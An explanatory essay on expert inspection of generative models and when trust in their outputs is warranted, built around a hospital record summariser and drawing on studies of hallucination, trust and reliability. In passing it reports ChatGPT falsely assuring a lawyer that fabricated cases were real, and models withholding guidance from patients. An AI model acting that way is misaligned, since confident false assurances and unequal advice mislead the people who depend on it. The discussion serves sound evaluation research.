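# Expert inspection of generative models: how far can trust in their outputs be warranted?

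## What does it mean to inspect a generative model, and to trust it?

In expert inspection of a generative model, people trained in the field the model's outputs are about examine those outputs, or the model's behaviour, to judge how good or reliable they are. A generative model is a computer model that produces new text, images or other data, whereas a classifier picks its answer from a fixed list. Given a chest X-ray, a classifier returns "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", and anyone who later learns the diagnosis can check the answer. A generative model given the same X-ray might return a paragraph. Physicians, lawyers and other domain experts are needed to judge outputs like this, often without an answer key. They need not know how the model works.

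Suppose a hospital is considering buying a model to summarise patient records. The model turns years of physicians' notes about a patient into a page of prose. Before buying it, the hospital asks some of its own physicians to try it and say whether the staff can trust it.

The University of California, San Diego ran a real trial of this sort in August and September 2024, described in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026). Ten physicians tried a summariser on recent patient records in a test environment. They marked 133 summaries as positive and 75 as negative, and wrote comments on 147 of the 208. Two reviewers sorted the comments and counted 71 instances of praise, 46 complaints of missing information, 20 of confusing content and five of invented or erroneous content. The tool ran on the first release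 of GPT-4, from March 2023, so the counts are weak evidence about current models. The exercise is still typical, with a handful of experts reviewing a couple of hundred outputs and a final judgement that the tool was acceptable as an aid to reading the record.

### Drawing from a distribution

A generative model does not hold one stored reply for each request. Training fits it to a large body of examples until it approximates their probability distribution, meaning how likely each possible text or image is. To generate an output is to draw from that distribution, much as one draws a ball from an urn in which some colours are commoner than others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe language models, the generative models that produce text, in these terms. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and define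 the model's error rate as the probability that a draw lands in E:

err = p̂(E)

Here p̂ is the distribution the model has learned. When a user supplies a prompt, the relevant distribution is the one over replies to that prompt.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3, a language model, was asked for the first author's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Someone who asked only once would have seen one definite date, with no sign that the next attempt would give a different one.

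A generative model's false outputs can look just like its true ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that fitting a model to a distribution of texts leads to some errors even when every training example is true. This is because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so nothing in the training separates a true statement about them from a plausible false one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any later training meant to correct it.

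A summary of a medical record, unlike a birthday, has no single right answer. Two competent physicians would choose different facts and words, and both summaries could be good. Kahl and colleagues attribute some of the omissions in San Diego to the tool's use of one fixed prompt for emergency physicians and primary care physicians, who want different things from a record. Specialists within one field also differ. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), 15 surgeons who rated generated summaries agreed only moderately, and the margins of uncertainty for overall quality and completeness were wide enough to include poor agreement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that an output can be partly correct, and that some uses, such as advice on a life choice, have no clear benchmark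 of correctness. Inspectors therefore have to draw the line between V and E that the mathematics takes as given.

### One summary, or the summaries to come

A physician in the hospital's trial could be judging whether a particular summary is right or whether the model's summaries will be right. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) makes this distinction for classifiers. It defines trusting a prediction as trusting it enough to act on it, and trusting a model as expecting it to behave reasonably once deployed. In Kalai and colleagues' notation, judging one summary means placing a single text in V or E, while judging the model means estimating p̂(E).

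Trusting an output and trusting the model that produced it are separate judgments. A physician who has compared a summary with the record line by line can accept it and still think the model poor. A model can also produce a run of correct outputs and still fail elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and was right on 94 percent of the posts held back for testing. Reading the predictions alone would not have exposed the classifier's flaw, but when they traced which words drove one prediction, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject.

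Doshi-Velez, in *Validation with Large Generative Models*, argues that for large models much of validation has to move from statistical checks in advance to human checks of a particular output at the moment of use. This seems right, since no trial can cover everything such a model might produce. But the hospital still has to judge the model itself, because it must decide whether to buy it before most of the patients have arrived, and because a summary saves a physician no reading if it must be checked against the entire record.

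### Ways of inspecting

Most inspection consists of reading samples. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) reports interviews with eight people who develop or work with systems built on language models. All eight read outputs by hand, from comparing two or three to reading through a list of 1,000, because automatic scores did not predict success at their task. One start-up founder gathered a few people in a conference room to read through a large number of outputs. He particularly wanted to catch the occasional bad one, since a few of those could make users lose trust in his product.

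In interactive inspection, a person changes the input or the model's settings and watches how the output responds. A physician could move a penicillin allergy from the first note in a test record to the fortieth and see whether the summary still mentions it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), participants adjust a model's settings until its output matches a given target, and their success indicates how well they understand what the settings do. The task distinguished models in which each setting controls one distinct feature from models in which a single setting affects several features.

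Once the model has been purchased and is in daily use, the physician has one patient, one summary and a few minutes to decide whether to act on what she reads. She did not choose the case, and she will probably never see a second summary generated from the same record. Kahl and colleagues note that she is responsible for verifying the summary and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it. She is judging this one summary, and her verdict becomes evidence about the model only if somebody collects it along with her colleagues' verdicts and counts them.

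Computer scientists also use "model inspection" in a more technical sense. In *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), the term includes methods that relate an output to the model's inner structure, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or groups of its artificial neurons. Domain experts seldom have the access or the training for such work, so they judge the model from outside.

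### Trust and the contract

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance means acting on an output or adopting it as one's own judgement. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish the two because people also rely on systems for reasons other than trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. A physician may rely on a summary she does not trust if she cannot get through the record before the patient goes to theatre.

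*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust more exactly. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if the person believes the model can keep it and accepts vulnerability to what the model does. Trust therefore requires a perceived risk. Physicians in a trial on test records, where no patient can come to harm, neither trust nor distrust the summariser in this sense until they use it on the ward. During the trial they are assessing it, and Jacovi and colleagues compare an expert in that position to a teacher evaluating students.

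A contract, in their usage, is any behaviour, explicit or implied, that the user counts on. For the hospital, one contract might be that a summary leaves out no drug allergy, and another that it gives the severity of a diagnosis as the specialist gave it. According to the physician's comment, a summary in San Diego broke the second contract by describing a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "moderate" when the cardiology note had "severe". A model can keep one contract and break another, so any question about whether we can trust it needs to specify what we are trusting it to do.

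The contract should also specify the context, since a model might include every allergy from short records but omit some from long ones. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than chance. If its users learn which kinds of cases it tends to get right, they can trust it on those cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed.

The contract also makes open-ended outputs easier to assess. There is no single right summary of a record that contains a penicillin allergy, but a summary that omits the allergy breaks the allergy contract, however well it reads. Physicians who disagree about style and emphasis can still agree on that. Some qualities of a good summary, such as whether it gives a fair picture of the patient, remain a matter of judgement.

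Trustworthiness is a model's capacity to keep the contract. People can trust a model that lacks this capacity or distrust one that has it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, a condition that needs its own test. Philosophers sometimes require more. Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey accounts of trust in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*. They describe trust in its most general form as reliance plus some "extra factor", and report disagreement over whether trust in AI is possible or desirable.

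### Trusting too much and too little

Over-trust means trusting a model more than the evidence about it supports, and under-trust means trusting it less. Both depend on the evidence available at the time, so a physician who stops checking a model's summaries after three good ones over-trusts the model, even if it later turns out to be excellent.

Over-trust leads people to act on errors. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all produced by a language model. The equivalent in a hospital is a clinician prescribing penicillin based on a summary that omitted the patient's allergy to it.

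Under-trust is harder to see, because the loss is help that nobody used. Kahl and colleagues cite research in which clinicians spent over five minutes reviewing a single patient's chart, and notes had grown 60 percent longer in a decade. A physician who ignores a good summary saves none of that time, and may miss something in the notes that the summary would have shown her. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes what may be a case of this. Access to generated summaries did not save physicians a statistically significant amount of time in completing a questionnaire about patients, and comments suggested that some of them had disregarded the summaries entirely over minor perceived inaccuracies. The study did not measure such aversion directly, and disregarding the summaries would have been sensible if small errors in a summary tend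 to accompany large ones.

### Accepting and rejecting outputs

Whatever an inspector feels about a model, her verdicts on single outputs fall into four cells, provided a contract settles what counts as right.

| | Inspector accepts the output | Inspector rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Output is wrong** | Missed error | Detected error |

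The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the inspector identifies as wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that she identifies as wrong. Suppose 20 of 200 summaries omit an allergy, and a physician rejects 15 of those 20 along with 9 of the 180 sound ones. Her detection rate is 75 percent and her false-alarm rate is 5 percent. Neither figure means much by itself, since a physician who rejected every summary would have a detection rate of 100 percent but also a false-alarm rate of 100 percent.

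Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse such checking with signal detection theory, which distinguishes a person's sensitivity, or how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, or her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. A cautious physician and a careless one may have the same sensitivity but quite different rates of missed errors and false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach to the monitoring of AI systems, and notes that a poorly designed interface, too little time, or gaps in attention, motivation or training can keep a person from noticing the relevant cues.

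Real verdicts are less clear-cut than the table implies. Some San Diego physicians marked a summary as positive and then criticised it in their comments. Omissions also make inspection harder. A physician can see a wrong severity in a summary and look it up, but when one summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, nothing in the text showed that something was missing. Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect than invented information.

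For the same reason, the hospital cannot calculate its physicians' detection rate from their ordinary verdicts. An accepted summary with an unnoticed error looks just like an accepted summary without one. The usual remedy is to plant known errors among the outputs without telling the inspectors where they are. The hospital could delete the penicillin allergy from a sound summary and see which physicians notice. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of real baggage to test screeners. Some of those images look unrealistic, and a hospital that planted only crude mistakes would have the same problem, because it would measure only how often its physicians catch crude mistakes.

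## When is trust in a model's outputs justified?

Suppose two physicians trust the summariser after the hospital's trial. One trusts it because she compared its summaries with the patients' records and found nothing missing, the other because the summaries seemed beautifully written. Both might use the model for years without harm to a patient, but only the first seems to have good grounds for her trust. Accounts of justified trust disagree about whether this is right, and why, and the answer affects what a hospital should ask its inspectors to do.

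### The causal test

Jacovi and colleagues judge whether trust is warranted by what caused it. On their definition, a person's trust in a model is warranted if a change in the model's ability to keep its contract would change that trust. They give the example of a model with an attractive interface. Good interfaces often accompany good models because developers with large budgets tend to build both, but a user whose trust comes from the interface has unwarranted trust, since they would go on trusting the model if its predictions got worse.

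Fluent prose can have the same effect. Suppose the summariser never omits a drug allergy, and the physician trusts it to list them all because she admires its writing. If the vendor replaced it with a version that wrote equally well but left out one allergy in ten, she would trust it just as much. Her trust was therefore unwarranted even in the original model, which listed every allergy. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model, and that there may never be an error that reveals it. The physician who compared enough summaries with records would find the missing allergies and trust the new version less.

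The admirer of good prose is realistic. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which people took fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility, whether or not the content was accurate. Her trust matters to the hospital even if no patient ever suffers from it. When the vendor updates the model, she would trust the new version too. The hospital may also count her favourable opinion as evidence that the model lists allergies, when it is only evidence that the model writes well.

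Distrust is likewise warranted if it comes from the model's inability to meet the contract. If a physician rejects the summaries because she dislikes computers, her distrust is unwarranted, even if the model turns out to be poor.

Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that researchers can turn the definition into an experiment. Using test records, the hospital could give half its physicians a version with some allergies deleted and see whether they trust it less than the other physicians trust the unaltered version. Simply asking physicians whether they trust the model would not distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust.

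Ferrario and Loi also find the test incomplete, because trust and trustworthiness come in degrees and a causal link between them does not determine how much trust is right. If the model went from omitting no allergies to omitting one in ten, and a physician's confidence in the allergy list fell from 99 percent to 98, her trust would pass the test even though she still trusted the model far too much.

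Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways a trustworthy model can lead users to trust it. Intrinsic trust arises when the user understands how the model reached its output and the reasoning matches her idea of good reasoning, as people trust a doctor who supports a claim with respected studies. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as people trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, which must test the model on cases like those where people will later rely on it.

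Expert opinion is one such form of evaluation. It lets people who cannot judge the model themselves trust it on an expert's word. For example, a ward nurse might trust the summariser because the trial physicians recommended it. If the physicians recommended it because its prose impressed them, their trust is unwarranted and so is the nurse's, even if it was sensible to listen to them.

### Opacity and transparency

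Intrinsic trust in a language model is hard to achieve because nobody can fully follow its workings. The philosopher Paul Humphreys described this problem in his work on computer simulations, and *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) starts from his definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

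Durán and Formanek take the relevant elements to be the steps of a justification, and they say a person can fail to know them in two ways. She may lack access to them, perhaps because the computer generates and discards them too fast. Or she may have access but be unable to survey them, meaning to check them all in the time she has. Someone who knows how the hardware works can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but a language model carries out billions of arithmetic operations for each word it generates. Checking one billion of them at one per second would take more than thirty years.

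If justified belief in a result required people to survey every step, nobody could justifiably believe the results of any large computation. Julian Newman, whose argument Durán and Formanek discuss, blames this opacity on poor software engineering and holds that well-built software is not opaque. They reply that good engineering itself deliberately hides details from people. Newman's argument is also harder to apply to a trained model, because no engineer wrote its weights.

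People often respond to opacity by seeking transparency, which means showing how a model's inner workings led to its output. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, gives the example of BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for drugs. Early in the covid pandemic, it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment. A diagram of the links between drugs, proteins and disease showed that baricitinib acts on a protein involved in how the virus enters cells. Someone who can read the diagram has a reason to take the suggestion seriously.

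Durán doubts that this sort of reason is enough. His counterexample is a classifier that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its measured accuracy was about 95 percent. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, so it had found some real pattern in the original photographs. Durán argues that the functions that produced an output cannot also justify it, because that would be circular. No set of facial measurements could justify the belief that someone is a criminal, since being a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances.

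The example is a stronger objection to accuracy than to transparency as a basis for trust. The classifier's test score of 95 percent gave no warning against accepting its verdicts. Learning that it relied on the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth is a good reason to reject them, and Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency could say something similar.

### Justification from a reliable process

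Durán and Formanek propose a different source of justification, which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. People justifiably believe what they see in good light without knowing how the retina works. Likewise, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that most of its outputs are true.

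In his later chapter, Durán defines "true" as adequate for the purpose at hand, which suits summaries better than a stricter sense would. He also treats reliability as a tendency, not merely a past record. Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so people have to infer it from what he calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types.

| Type of indicator | Examples | What it might mean for the summariser |
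|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, low error rates, careful handling of data, validation against observations | Few omissions on test records whose allergies the hospital already knows |
| Computer-based scientific practice | Expert knowledge, sound use of a field's concepts and theories | Physicians helped to decide what a summary must contain |
| Social construction of reliability | Debate, testing, replication, acceptance by scientific and other communities | Other hospitals repeated the tests and got similar results |

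Durán does not regard the face classifier as reliable, despite its good technical performance, because its builders drew on no defensible theory of crime. He adds that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. For example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local clinicians.

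Durán doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. Physicians' verdicts on a sample of summaries are one indicator among many, and he gives no rule for a hospital whose physicians like a model that does poorly on the test records. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies the theory to forensic evidence, makes the comparative claim that the outputs of reliable algorithms are "better justified" than those of unreliable ones. This is easier to defend, but a hospital needs to know whether a summary is justified enough to act on.

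Ferrario, in *Through the Sands of Time* (2023), raises a different worry, that computational reliabilism risks being circular when applied to AI. The outputs would deserve trust because the system is reliable, but the system would count as reliable because it tends to produce outputs that deserve trust. A contract avoids this circularity because a hospital can count missing allergies without first deciding what "trustworthy" means.

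Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, give a reason not to let the designer choose the contract. They imagine a cancer-detecting system whose design leaves it unable to recognise ordinary tumours. It does everything its designers planned, but it is plainly less trustworthy than a system that can recognise them. Simion and Kelp hold that a system is trustworthy if it has a strong disposition to meet the obligations that come with its function. By that standard, a clinical summariser should list allergies whether or not the vendor promised it would.

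### The user and the assessment

Computational reliabilism oddly implies that the physician who admires the prose is justified in believing each summary, because the model is reliable, even though her trust in the model fails the causal test. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that Durán and Formanek left out part of the process that produces a belief, namely what the person makes of the computer's output.

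Their example is a robot that helps police search buildings for radioactive material. Its screen may label an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator might conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be more cautious. The robot also maps radiation, but only from solid objects. In a contaminated laboratory, an officer who knows this and one who does not could form different beliefs from the same map about where it is safe to walk.

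One physician can form beliefs more reliably than another who uses the same model. Suppose the model summarizes the records of 100 patients with allergies and leaves the allergy out of four summaries. A physician who takes every summary as complete forms 96 correct beliefs about allergies. Her colleague knows that the model omits more from long records, so he looks up the allergies himself whenever the record is long. If three of the four omissions come from long records, he forms 99 correct beliefs. How often real physicians catch such errors has to be measured.

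Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a process must produce a higher rate of true beliefs to count as reliable when the moral stakes are higher. A rate of 96 percent may be good enough for recording a patient's occupation but not a penicillin allergy. Some philosophers deny that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified. They can still accept that stakes affect whether to act on it, which has much the same practical result for the hospital.

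A physician can judge whether a process is reliable only from the evidence she has, so she needs reasons to think it is. Schmidt and Blatt expect that most users will have to get these reasons from certifiers, institutions that would assess the system together with the people who use it. Developers would have to give the certifiers a list of their main design choices and the problems they foresee. Certification would therefore require some of the transparency that reliabilists hoped to do without.

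Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, looks for reliability in the assessment of the model. He works with credences, or degrees of confidence. Let c be a physician's confidence that the model is trustworthy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let r be the objective probability that it is. To give r a meaning, Ferrario imagines many copies of the system at work in different places and takes r to be the chance that one of them meets a set standard at a given time. The physician's confidence is justified if it came from a reliable assessment process, which is one that tends to produce credences satisfying

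|c − r| ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin of error. Suppose r is 0.9, and the physician who likes the prose is 0.9 confident. She has hit the exact figure, but she would have given the same figure to a bad model that wrote well, so her confidence is not justified. The physician who compared summaries with records and arrived at 0.85 is justified if that method usually comes within, say, 0.1 of the right answer.

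This fills the gap in the causal test by giving a standard for how much trust is right. Too little confidence fails to meet it, as does too much. It also implies that the hospital's trial justifies confidence only if trials of that kind tend to judge models correctly. But nobody knows r, and Ferrario describes its use as mainly theoretical. To measure how reliable its trials are, a hospital would have to find out how the models it had assessed later performed, and few hospitals will have assessed enough summarisers to do this.

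### Which cases count

Reliability is a rate, so it depends on which cases are counted. Philosophers call this set of cases the reference class. *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) shows that it is not obvious which reference class to use.

If reliability were measured over every possible input, nearly every model would be unreliable. An image classifier with no "don't know" category will label a picture of pure static as some object. Buijsman cites an experiment in which researchers rotated images of vehicles and the classifier got 97 percent of the possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet such classifiers do well on the sorts of pictures people normally give them, and he thinks people can form justified beliefs from their outputs in those conditions. The reference class must therefore be smaller than all possible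 inputs, but it is hard to say how much smaller.

Suppose the summariser states the main diagnosis correctly for 95 percent of all patients but for only 70 percent of those with rare diseases. Of 1,000 patients, 40 have a rare disease. The summariser is right for 28 of them and for 922 of the other 960. A physician believes the diagnosis in the summary of a patient with a rare disease. Her belief comes from a process that is right 95 percent of the time if we count all patients, but 70 percent of the time if we count only those with rare diseases.

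Buijsman argues that we cannot narrow the physician's process to "believing the summariser about rare diseases". Most philosophers who have tried to say what makes two beliefs products of the same process look to what happens in the believer's mind, and a physician who simply accepts summaries does the same thing whether the disease is rare or common. The alternative is to divide the process by every factor that affects accuracy, but that division has no clear stopping point. Rare diseases with long records would be separated from rare diseases with short ones, and so on until each class contained only right outputs or only wrong ones. Even adding two numbers would then count as a reliable way to multiply them, if the class contained only 2 × 2.

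Buijsman himself proposes restricting the class by the content of the belief and by how similar the input is to the actual one. For the patient with the rare disease, that suggests a figure nearer 70 percent. He also describes software that guessed people's gender from photographs and was right about 99 percent of the time for white men but only 65.3 percent for the group it classified least accurately. All of these people had normal faces, so restricting the class to normal inputs would not have separated the groups.

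Cases are similar only in particular respects, and the respects that affect a model may not be the ones an expert would think of. A physician knows that a rare disease makes a case unusual, but she might never guess that the model does worse on records scanned from paper.

The hospital can partly address this by specifying the class in the contract and asking for a separate figure for rare diseases, though that figure will rest on few cases. A physician who knows both figures and knows her patient's disease is rare should use the lower one. But if the model has replaced the rare disease with a common one, she can't tell from the summary that the lower figure applies.

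### Being able to inspect and contest an output

Karnatak and colleagues think that users need more than a reliable model. A person's reliance on a particular output is warranted, in their view, only if she has adequate grounds to rely on it, check it, contest it or set it aside. They take accuracy for granted and add three conditions:

- *Epistemic humility.* The system makes its limits clear at the moment when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, indicates what she should do about them, and keeps doing so over several turns of conversation.
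- *Epistemic access.* The user can in practice find out what evidence supports a claim and why the system selected it, and can challenge the output.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice.* The system does not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

Karnatak and colleagues hold that each condition is necessary, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. They argue for this by removing the conditions one at a time and pointing to the defect that remains. This shows that the conditions are distinct, but not that reliance is unwarranted whenever one of them fails. Each condition therefore has to be tested against its own cases.

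An evaluation of three commercial legal research tools that attach sources to their answers found that the versions tested hallucinated in response to 17 to 33 percent of queries. Some of these responses cited a real case that did not support the claim, an error a lawyer could discover only by reading the case. At these error rates, a lawyer who cannot check an answer has little justification for relying on it.

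People often reasonably rely on results they cannot inspect. A physician cannot check a potassium level by looking at the number, but she acts on it because the laboratory calibrates its machines and outsiders audit its work. Karnatak and colleagues allow the required level of access to vary with context, and they would accept other kinds of audit where a company cannot disclose its sources, a position close to that of the reliabilists. Access seems necessary when a model's reliability is modest or is unknown for the kind of case at hand, and unnecessary when there is good evidence that the model is reliable for such cases. Access also helps less with omissions, since links from a summary to the record cover only what the summary includes.

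Their example of a failure of humility is the court brief with the invented citations. After others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. A warning on the first answer would have helped little if it was missing from the second. Still, the user needs to know the system's limits, and she can learn them from other people. For example, a trained police officer knows that the robot's map covers only solid objects, regardless of what appears on the screen.

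Warnings can also mislead users. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system for policy research that declined to answer 40 to 70 percent of questions when it had only about 50 reports to draw on. Users concluded that it was not very capable. They did not start to read a refusal as a sign of missing evidence until the collection had grown to more than 4,000 reports and refusals had fallen below 10 percent.

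Resistance to epistemic injustice is the hardest condition to assess. In an audit of models that match résumés to jobs, researchers changed only the names, and the models favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 percent of the racial comparisons. Such rankings are a poor guide to merit for recruiters, so a reliabilist who measured reliability separately for each group would also object to them.

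The medical example is different because the problem is what the models left out. Researchers put the same clinical problems to several models, once as a patient and once as a physician, and the models gave fuller guidance to the supposed physician. The patient's answer might contain no false statement, so he may be warranted in believing what it says. But he is not warranted in relying on it as complete advice, and he may be unable to tell that anything is missing. An automated judge often missed omissions too, finding no harmful ones in 73 percent of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful.

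None of the three conditions looks necessary in every case, because a user can sometimes get the same grounds for trust from training, audits or certifiers. Karnatak and colleagues are still right that an accuracy rate alone leaves something out, since a physician who knows only that 95 percent of summaries are correct cannot tell which ones are wrong.

### Whether trusting means ceasing to check

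A physician with good access to the evidence could check every summary, but it would then be odd to say that she trusted the model. Ferrario and Loi build on theories they call "trust as anti-monitoring", which hold that trusting someone means relying on them with little or no supervision. They distinguish willingness to rely on a model without monitoring it from the belief that the model is trustworthy, since a physician can have either without the other.

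Ferrario and Loi use "paradigmatic trust" only for cases where someone both believes that a model works as promised and relies on it without monitoring. Their example is a physician who has used a model many times, learned its patterns of error and discussed its workings with the engineers. If she stops checking because of what she has learned, her trust is justified as well as warranted. A physician who loves new technology may instead stop checking because colleagues praised the model or because it is pleasant to use. A careful physician may believe that the model works as promised and still check it, while a newcomer who has never used it has no such belief and checks everything.

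On this view, a person who keeps inspecting a model's outputs shows that she doesn't trust the model, or at least that she trusts it less. Ferrario and Loi argue that checks can give her reason to trust the model more in future, but cannot add trust to the period when she was still checking. The hospital's trial is therefore compatible with a great deal of trust later on, but a physician who verifies a summary before using it is not trusting the model in that instance.

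A physician's reasons for not checking the model also matter. According to Ferrario and Loi, she does not have this kind of warranted trust if she wants to monitor the model but is not free to. A physician who relies on an unchecked summary because her patient is about to go into surgery may not trust the model at all.

A physician's lack of trust in a model can benefit the patient. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a model about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. He checks which parts of the image most influenced the model, finds that they lie far from the lesion, and follows his own judgement. The patient depends on the dermatologist and the model together, which Ferrario and Loi call the AI-user dyad. She has more reason to trust the dyad because the dermatologist did not fully trust the model.

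Ferrario and Loi want trust to be both warranted and largely free of monitoring, but these aims can conflict over time. Suppose a physician stops checking a summariser's output in January, for excellent reasons, and an update in March makes it omit allergies. In January her trust depended on the model's quality, because she would have noticed if it were worse. By April she has no way of noticing, so like the colleague who admired the prose, she would trust the model whether it was good or bad.

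The hospital can avoid this by having someone else keep checking. If a pharmacist compares a sample of summaries with the records every month, and the hospital tells its staff when the results get worse, the physician can stop checking and her trust will still respond to changes in the model. If she still verifies every line after months of good results, she is probably trusting the model too little and losing the time the summaries were meant to save, unless the pharmacist's samples have included few patients like hers.

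## Why keep domain experts in the loop?

Having a pharmacist compare summaries with records every month, or a physician check each summary before using it, costs the hospital money. The hospital could instead test the model more thoroughly before buying it, or have a second model do the checking. The four main arguments for keeping people with medical training involved support different jobs for them, from checking every summary to writing the standards that a program then applies.

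### Too many possible outputs to test

Doshi-Velez and Glassman, in *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, argue from two premises:

1. A large language model can receive so many kinds of input, and return so many different outputs, that no set of tests could represent them all.
2. Whether an output is correct depends partly on what the user wants it for.

Tests before release can reveal a model's problems but cannot establish that it is reliable. A model that summarises a few patients' notes badly in a test deserves doubt, but one that summarises them well may still fail on the ward. The user therefore has to check the output when she uses it.

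Older systems were easier to test because they did less. Someone who built a summariser for news articles could collect thousands of articles that journalists had summarised in bullet points, train the system on some and test it on the rest. But nobody can list all the documents that people will ask a language model to summarise, and most of them have no human summary to compare the model's with.

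Even for a single patient record, what a summary should include depends on the reader's purpose. One physician may read it to find the patient's chronic conditions, and another to check whether a new drug would react badly with something the patient already takes. A summary that serves the first physician well could omit what the second needs. Doshi-Velez and Glassman think such omissions do more harm than irrelevant additions, which a reader can skip. They also give the example of meeting minutes that leave out a minority view, which is then lost to everyone who reads only the minutes.

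One objection to expert review is that checking every output may take more time than the model saves. Suppose a physician needs five minutes to read a record and one minute to read its summary. If she checks the summary against the whole record, she spends six minutes, one more than reading the record alone.

She could check only part of it. Looking for one kind of error is worth her time if

p × d × L > c

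where p is the probability that the summary contains the error, d is her detection rate, L is the loss if she acts on the error, and c is the cost of looking. Suppose it takes half a minute to open the allergy list, one summary in 100 omits an allergy, and she would catch three quarters of those omissions. The check is then worthwhile if an omission does more harm than the loss of about 67 minutes of her time. A missed penicillin allergy can kill, so she should look. Even if only one summary in 10,000 omitted an allergy, the threshold would be about 111 hours, and she should probably still look. A wrong former occupation would rarely justify the half minute.

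The objection is therefore a reason not to require experts to check everything, but they can still be asked to check what matters most. Doshi-Velez and Glassman would like software to make such checks easier. It could group the material that a summary left out and show the physician the most common items first, or the rarest. If a summary consists of sentences copied from the record, a program can work out exactly what is missing. If the model has rewritten everything, another model would have to judge what is missing, and it could also overlook the allergy.

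Doshi-Velez and Glassman also concede that, with enough testing and redesign, people could become confident in a model that summarises clinical notes for one department, where the records are alike and the readers want similar things. Their argument is much stronger against a single summariser that every department uses for its own purposes.

The argument also supports checking by users, whoever they are. In a hospital the users are physicians. But a tenant who asks a model to summarise her lease would have to check the summary without any legal training, and the argument does not require that an expert help her.

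### Standards that emerge from looking

Another argument for keeping experts is that nobody can test for a fault she has not thought of, and people think of some faults only when they see them. If so, the hospital cannot write a complete list of test requirements in advance and leave the rest to a program. Somebody who can recognise a bad summary has to read some summaries first.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. The tool suggests criteria, and the user edits them and grades some outputs as good or bad. Meanwhile, EvalGen generates several candidate checks for each criterion, some in code and some as instructions to a language model, and keeps those that agree best with the user's grades.

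Nine people who had built products or company software on language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and, from each, up to three well-known people or things that GPT-3.5-Turbo had extracted, with a sentence about each one. The model had been instructed not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants added criteria after they came across new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted existing ones. One participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike", and had to decide whether that broke the rule against hashtags. Two others reached opposite decisions on the same question. Shankar and colleagues call this shift in standards "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helps them work out what those criteria should be. One participant who had begun with a list of criteria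 said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

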